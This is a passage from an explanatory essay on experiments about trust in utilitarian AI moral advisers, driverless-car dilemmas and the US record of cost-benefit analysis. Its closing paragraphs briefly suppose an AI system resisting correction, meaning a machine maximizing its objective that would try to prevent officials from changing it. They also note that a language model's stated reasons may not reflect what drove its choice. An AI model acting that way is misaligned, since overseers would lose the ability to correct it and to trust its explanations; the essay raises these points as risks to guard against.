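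Participants also expected AI to be more utilitarian. They were more surprised when it gave non-utilitarian advice, and more surprised when humans gave utilitarian advice. In the last experiment, 377 people read about a man who must kill a random colleague to stop a bomb from killing the others. They compared four advisers, who each judged three versions of the case:

- One always recommended killing the colleague.
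- One never did.
- One did only when it would save 1,000 people instead of five.
- One did only when the person deciding was a woman, which is morally irrelevant.

Participants most trusted the adviser who never recommended killing and least trusted the last adviser. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 percent chose the one who always recommended killing, about twice the share expected from guessing. An earlier version with 189 people did not include that adviser, and its participants thought the erratic adviser was most likely to be the AI. People may think of AI both as a cold calculator and as a machine that makes senseless mistakes.

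The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarizes the research as finding that people expect AI to be more utilitarian and trust it less for that reason. But utilitarian advice also reduced trust in humans, and it did not reduce trust in AI significantly more in either of the first two experiments. In the second experiment, after Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, advice to kill someone as a means to an end reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI ones.

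Expecting AI to be utilitarian can't easily explain the whole gap in trust between AI and human advisers either, because participants still trusted AI less when both gave the same advice. However, one piece of non-utilitarian advice may not have changed what they expected from the AI next. The more participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again, but the more they agreed with an AI, the less they expected to agree again, as if they thought its good advice was luck. Even so, they tended to rate AI advisers above the middle of the trust scale.

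### Blame for robots and trust in chatbots

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people expected a robot more than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many. Myers and Everett report that people also blamed the robot less for doing so, which fits the smaller penalty for AI advisers in their own second experiment. People may forgive a robot for a choice that would seem callous in a person and still prefer to take advice from someone else.

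Other experiments on blame found different results. Hedrih (2023), in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, describes three by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, with 625 Chinese undergraduates in all. In the first, students judged an AI less moral and more blameworthy than a human whether or not it diverted the trolley. In the second, which used the footbridge dilemma, they condemned humans and AI equally for pushing. In the third, they again blamed an AI more than a human for diverting the trolley. Because participants and questions differed so much across studies, it is hard to say whether people generally blame machines more or less than humans.

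People may also react differently to a machine they have talked to. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao. In the experiment, 447 people in China talked with a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. Some got a warm chatbot that used emojis, and others got a formal, efficient one. The chatbot then gave a utilitarian or a rule-based answer to a moral dilemma.

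When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to trust the warm chatbot more. In life-or-death cases, they saw more moral agency and emotion in the formal one, particularly when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. Overall, they attributed slightly more moral emotion to a chatbot that would harm one person to save more people, perhaps because they took this as concern for those it would save. This suggests that utilitarian advice need not sound cold, but it doesn't contradict Myers and Everett, because people can see moral emotion in a chatbot without trusting it.

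### Driverless cars

People can also reject a utilitarian machine even when they trust it to work as promised. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) surveyed Americans online about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred to ride in ones that always protected their passengers. They also disapproved of making the sacrifice compulsory and said they would be less willing to buy a car under such a rule.

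An invented example shows why people might approve of the cars and still not want one. Suppose every emergency forces a car to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions. If the chance of being the passenger in such an emergency is one in a million a year, the chance of being one of the pedestrians is ten in a million. Your yearly risk of death, per million, is then:

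| | Other cars save the most people | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car saves the most people | 1 | 11 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 10 |

You are slightly safer in a car that protects you, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 10 instead of 1. Unlike Regan's Whiff and Poof, who failed to coordinate even though they wanted the same result, each buyer here has a selfish reason to choose the car that makes everyone less safe. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone.

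Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could increase deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose 1,000 people a year would die if everyone drove themselves, 100 if everyone used driverless cars, and 95 if those cars sacrificed their passengers when that saved more people. If 60 percent of drivers would switch to driverless cars without the law but only 20 percent would switch with it, the law raises annual deaths from 460 to 819. It reduces deaths only if more than about 59.7 percent of drivers still switch, because these dilemmas are much rarer than ordinary crashes. With numbers like these, a utilitarian government should let people buy cars that put their passengers first.

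### What the answers can show

These experiments isolate causes well. When two groups read the same advice and only the label "human" or "AI" differs, the label must explain any reliable difference in their ratings. The experiments are less informative about what a patient would do after using a hospital's program for a year. Myers and Everett acknowledge that they don't know whether people would use artificial advisers if given a real choice, and that their results may not hold outside Britain. Most trust games involve pennies. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* adds that people may be poor at predicting how they will judge a dilemma in the moment, because they misjudge their own future emotions. People who say they are reluctant to buy a car that might sacrifice its passenger could become less reluctant after ten years without such a crash, or more reluctant after a single one in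 the news.

An experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023), which Myers and Everett describe, tested whether advice changed people's minds. Participants read ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human adviser. The advice influenced how acceptable they found the sacrifice equally under both labels. People may therefore be influenced as much by a machine as by a human, even if they say they trust the machine less.

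### Being trusted and deserving trust

A utilitarian designer would see low trust mainly as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of better advice. Suppose a utilitarian adviser would do 10 points of good for each person who followed it, and a more conventional one would do 8. If half of all users followed the utilitarian adviser and three-quarters followed the conventional one, the conventional adviser would do more good, 6 points per user against 5. The designer could also try to explain the utilitarian advice better. Hiding the reasoning might win more users too, but it would give them good reason to distrust the adviser if they found out.

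Public distrust is an unreliable guide to which advice is wrong. A non-utilitarian may think the distrust reflects a real moral fault, because nobody should use a person as a mere means. But participants also trusted advisers less for recommending the malaria charity over the guide dog, even though that advice would have saved many children. Myers and Everett worry that developers who want people to trust their product will choose popular advice over good advice, which would make the product less trustworthy. They suggest AI could raise options that human advisers avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous.

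People can also trust a machine too much. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, they told participants that an AI had become far more intelligent, defining intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals it had. Participants rated the AI as much more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair, although nothing they had read implied that its goals had changed. This effect was about twice as large for an AI as for a human whose intelligence had increased.

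Whether a machine deserves trust depends on what someone is trusting it to do. The hospital robot that skips its promised midnight visit to Ada to do more good elsewhere may deserve the hospital's trust to maximize welfare. But it doesn't deserve Ada's trust to keep its promise, and she could reasonably refuse to rely on it even if she were a utilitarian.

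## The record of cost-benefit analysis in government

Governments have been adding up the good and bad effects of their decisions since the 1930s, so cost-benefit analysis is probably the longest trial by any institution of making decisions by calculating outcomes. It is only a partial trial of utilitarianism, because analysts measure effects in money instead of welfare, and laws often stop officials from choosing the option with the best total.

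### From flood control to Circular A-4

In the Flood Control Act of 1936, the US Congress declared that the federal government should take part in flood-control projects if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the costs. For decades, agencies used such comparisons mainly for dams and other public works. President Reagan extended them to regulation in 1981 with Executive Order 12291. Unless a law said otherwise, agencies could regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs, and they had to aim for the largest net benefit. President Clinton replaced this order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still the basis of federal regulatory review. Under it, the benefits need only "justify" the costs, and agencies may consider fairness and effects they can't measure.

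The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, reviews the rules and the analyses behind them. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) counts 449 reviews in 2025, including 98 of economically significant rules.

OMB's instructions to analysts are in Circular A-4, which dates from 2003. Hay and Xie (2023) note that the 2003 text told agencies to focus on US citizens and residents, a much narrower group than Bentham's, and to report effects abroad separately. A revision in November 2023 allowed more consideration of effects abroad, lowered the discount rate and let agencies give more weight to poorer people's gains and losses. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the revision was due to apply to most final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke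 it and bring back the 2003 text.

That order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), also required agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for each new one, and to keep the total cost of that year's new regulations well below zero. The cap counts only costs, so repealing a rule that costs industry $1 billion and prevents $10 billion worth of illness counts as a saving of $1 billion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features suggests that agencies minimizing this measure will tend to allow more illness, because the measure leaves illness out.

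In 2026, agencies work under the 1993 order, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 and a cap on costs. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out how the 1993 order applies to independent regulators. In 2023 OMB had revised Circular A-94, the companion document on federal spending, alongside Circular A-4 and given both the same income weights. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, points out that the government had not withdrawn the revised A-94, and OMB's list of circulars still included it in May 2026. An official assessing spending on a new dam can therefore still use income weights, although the guidance on dam safety rules no longer contains them.

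### Prices for lives and for time

Analysts value an effect by what the people affected would pay to get it or avoid it. They estimate the value of a lower risk of death from surveys or from the extra pay people earn in dangerous jobs. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives an example. If people would pay an average of $10 each to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

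US agencies value each prevented death at more than $10 million. For example, a rule on factory filters that lowered the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 2 million people would prevent about 20 deaths. At $12 million each, preventing them is worth $240 million, so the rule passes if it costs less than that.

Willingness to pay favors people with more money, but agencies use the same value per death for rich and poor. This is closer to Bentham than to the theory of willingness to pay. But a utilitarian would also consider how many good years of life each person loses, which a single value per death ignores.

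Analysts then discount later effects, which has a large influence on any policy with distant benefits.

| Guidance | Annual rate | Value today of $1 million in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 (2003), higher rate | 7% | $34,000 |
| Circular A-4 (2003), lower rate | 3% | $228,000 |
| Circular A-4 (2023) | 2% | $372,000 |
| British Green Book (2022) | 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years | $197,000 |

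At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, preventing 29 deaths in 50 years counts for slightly less than preventing one death now. Edgeworth would have objected that a pleasure is worth no less for being in the future. But the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies and projects, discounts money for other reasons too. Its 3.5 percent rate consists of 0.5 for impatience, 1 for the chance that some catastrophe makes the plan irrelevant, and 2 because people will probably be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them. A utilitarian can accept the last two and reject only the first. For health and lives, the Green Book starts at 1.5 percent, leaving out the 2 for growing wealth, because an extra year of life doesn't matter less to richer people.

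### Winners, losers and the weight of a dollar

After adding up a policy's costs and benefits, analysts usually apply a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. The policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually compensate them.

Suppose a rule gives $100 to someone earning $100,000 and costs someone earning $20,000 $80. It passes a cost-benefit test because the winner could pay the loser $90, leaving both $10 better off. If she doesn't pay, the richer person has gained at the poorer person's expense, and a utilitarian has to ask how much the money mattered to each of them.

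McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, explains the principle behind income weighting, that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a wealthy one. The 2023 circular's formula for the weight was

*w* = (income / median income)^−1.4

The 1.4 is the income elasticity of marginal utility, meaning that when income rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4 percent. The loser has a fifth of the winner's income, so a dollar to him counts about 9.5 times (5^1.4) as much as a dollar to the winner.

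| | Income | Change in dollars | Relative weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | $100,000 | +100 | 1 | +100 |
| Loser | $20,000 | −80 | 9.5 | −761 |
| Total | | +20 | | −661 |

The rule now fails badly. It would fail at any elasticity above about 0.14, so the exact value hardly matters here. The Green Book suggests 1.3, which makes the loss count about 8 times as much, though British departments seem to have rarely used its weights. Leaving the weights out isn't neutral, since it amounts to choosing an elasticity of zero. All these weights assume that two people with the same income get the same benefit from a dollar, which is a crude answer to the problem of interpersonal comparison.

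Many economists would still leave redistribution to taxes. Suppose the median income is $75,000, and a drain would save a household on $25,000 a year $1,000 while costing median households $4,000. With a weight of 4.7 on the poorer household, its saving counts as $4,700, so the drain passes. But if the median households gave the poorer household $2,000 in cash instead, everyone would be better off than with the drain. This is a good objection to the weights if somebody sends the cash. The agency deciding about the drain usually can't, so the objection depends on a hypothetical payment, just as the Kaldor–Hicks test does.

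Distributional weighting also faces practical objections. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, discuss problems with the models and data that the weights require. However, *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that weighting is feasible for many agencies.

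The unweighted method works especially poorly for policies that mainly move money. In a comment to OMB, Equitable Growth (2023) describes a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food aid, in which billions of dollars in benefit cuts appeared only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government. An unweighted sum of dollars counts such a transfer as zero, even if it leaves people hungry. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) presents an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant for exempting such rules from the required analysis.

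### Benefits without a price

Effects that analysts can't price can drop out of a decision even when everybody agrees that they exist. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited mercury emissions from power plants in 2011, it estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The only benefit of removing the mercury that it could price was preventing harm to the intelligence of children whose families eat fish they catch themselves. It valued that benefit at $4 million to $6 million. The filters used to meet the limits would also remove fine particles, a benefit worth tens of billions of dollars.

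In 2020 the EPA reversed its finding that the limits were "appropriate and necessary". It compared the costs with the $4 million to $6 million in mercury benefits it could price, and largely set aside the benefits of reducing particles. It said the mercury effects it couldn't price were not enough to make up the difference. Resources for the Future notes that the agency had argued that the benefits of reducing particles shouldn't count towards the rule's net benefits because they were a side effect. The limits stayed in force, and the EPA restored the finding in 2023.

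In January 2026, news organizations reported that the EPA would stop putting a price on some health benefits. The EPA's analysis of a rule on gas turbines confirms this. In it, the agency said it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" (the benefits of reducing fine particles and smog) because earlier figures had given a false sense of precision. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) adds that the policy covers every proposal from the agency's air office.

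Some headlines overstated the change. The EPA told Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, that it still considers effects on health, and it will keep estimating emissions. It is unclear whether the missing figure changed the turbine rule. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* describes the rule as a slight tightening that costs industry about $22.6 million a year. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) calls it a weakening, perhaps because it uses a different baseline.

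The EPA's reason is still weak. Resources for the Future observes that the agency reported uncertainty in its earlier analyses, and that its turbine analysis has only six lines on uncertainty about costs but still gives the costs in dollars. If a rule's health benefits lie between $10 million and $200 million, an estimate of $105 million could be far too high or far too low. But leaving the benefits out of the total has the same effect as estimating them at zero, which is certainly too low.

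### Critics and defenders

In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued that prices for life, health and nature are meaningless, that discounting makes harms in the distant future seem trivial, and that total costs and benefits don't show who gets hurt. With Rachel Massey, they also examined three past decisions that many people now admire: taking lead out of petrol, keeping dams out of the Grand Canyon, and strictly limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride. They argued that a cost-benefit analysis done at the time would probably have counted against all three.

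The example of leaded gasoline is mixed, because by 1985 the EPA had better data and its own cost-benefit analysis strongly supported a faster phase-out. Cost-benefit analysis has often favored other regulation too. *When Lives Don't Count* (Random Lengths News, 2026) cites an EPA study that estimated the benefits of the Clean Air Act from 1970 to 1990 at $22.2 trillion and the costs at $523 billion.

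In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), Matthew Adler and Eric Posner accept part of the criticism, agreeing that compensation nobody pays does nothing to justify a policy. They defend cost-benefit analysis as a decision procedure, an inexpensive and rough guide to overall welfare that officials can follow and other people can check. They would adjust the figures where people's preferences rest on mistakes, and they allow that welfare is not all that matters. Utilitarians have long drawn the same distinction between a criterion and a procedure, but here the procedure is a calculation, and it is justified because officials would do worse without it.

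Cass Sunstein, who ran OMB's regulatory office from 2009 to 2012, argues in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) that people worry about vivid dangers and neglect dull ones, and that using numbers makes officials look at what a rule will really do. An agency that refuses to put a price on a life still has to choose which rules to adopt. If it rejects a rule that would cost $5 million and save one life, it has in effect decided that the life isn't worth $5 million.

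Ackerman and Heinzerling seem right about what happens to effects without a price, and Adler, Posner and Sunstein seem right that there is no better routine. The 2026 dispute has also changed who supports cost-benefit analysis and who opposes it. Mondaq's *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis* notes that environmentalists used to dislike putting a price on health, and criticizes the way support for the method now depends on whose interests it threatens.

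### Checks on the calculation

OMB has never treated cost-benefit analysis as automatic. Both versions of its Circular A-4 tell analysts that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula", which Robinson considers one of the most important sentences in the document. She adds that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some give no figures for benefits at all. If the system has still worked tolerably well, that is partly because of other institutions.

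Legislatures can require agencies to regulate on grounds other than the total of costs and benefits. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) argues that the EPA's decision to stop pricing health benefits is narrower than critics claim, because the Clean Air Act sets its own standards for regulation, largely without weighing industry's costs against a monetary value for health. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the tighter standard for fine particles in June 2026, five months after the agency stopped pricing the benefits.

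Laws on consent, discrimination and medical records would also constrain a hospital's program, since they already bind the hospital whatever total its software calculates. But legislators, like the program's designers, can forbid only the actions they anticipate.

Agencies also have to publish most proposals and invite comments. OMB (2023) received 4,498 submissions on its draft circular, though Robinson cites a finding that only 185 were unique and substantive. Protest can still work. In 2003 the EPA abandoned an analysis that gave a lower value to the lives of people over 70, after seniors' organizations objected. Officials can also bypass the public. An Earthjustice lawyer told Random Lengths News that the turbine proposal gave no hint that the EPA might stop putting a price on health.

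OMB reviews a few hundred rules a year, but a program can make thousands of decisions an hour, too many for anyone to comment on each one. A hospital using such a program could instead publish the program's objective, such as the weight it gives to a child's life, and invite comments on that. If the program is a trained neural network, there may be no such number to publish.

Courts can reject an analysis that ignores an important effect. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down fuel-economy standards because the agency had put no value on cutting carbon emissions. The court accepted that the value was uncertain but said it was certainly not zero. A patient could similarly sue a hospital over its program. But judges reviewing an agency can examine the reasons it gave at the time, and the reasons a language model writes down may not be what determined its choice. A ruling would also come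 too late if the harm was irreversible.

Elections led to the revision of Circular A-4 and, less than fifteen months later, to the withdrawal of that revision. Such changes make policy less stable, but they let voters reject a set of weights or a discount rate. Voters need information to do so, and outside researchers can sometimes supply figures that an agency stops publishing. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants adds about $780 billion to the benefits lost.

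Patients don't elect the company that supplies a hospital's software. If a government ran the software, voters could replace the officials in charge, but this would help only if the software let the new officials change its objective. A machine built only to maximize its objective would have a reason to prevent an order to repeal a rule that its analysis favored, whereas civil servants in the same position will normally carry out the order if it is lawful.
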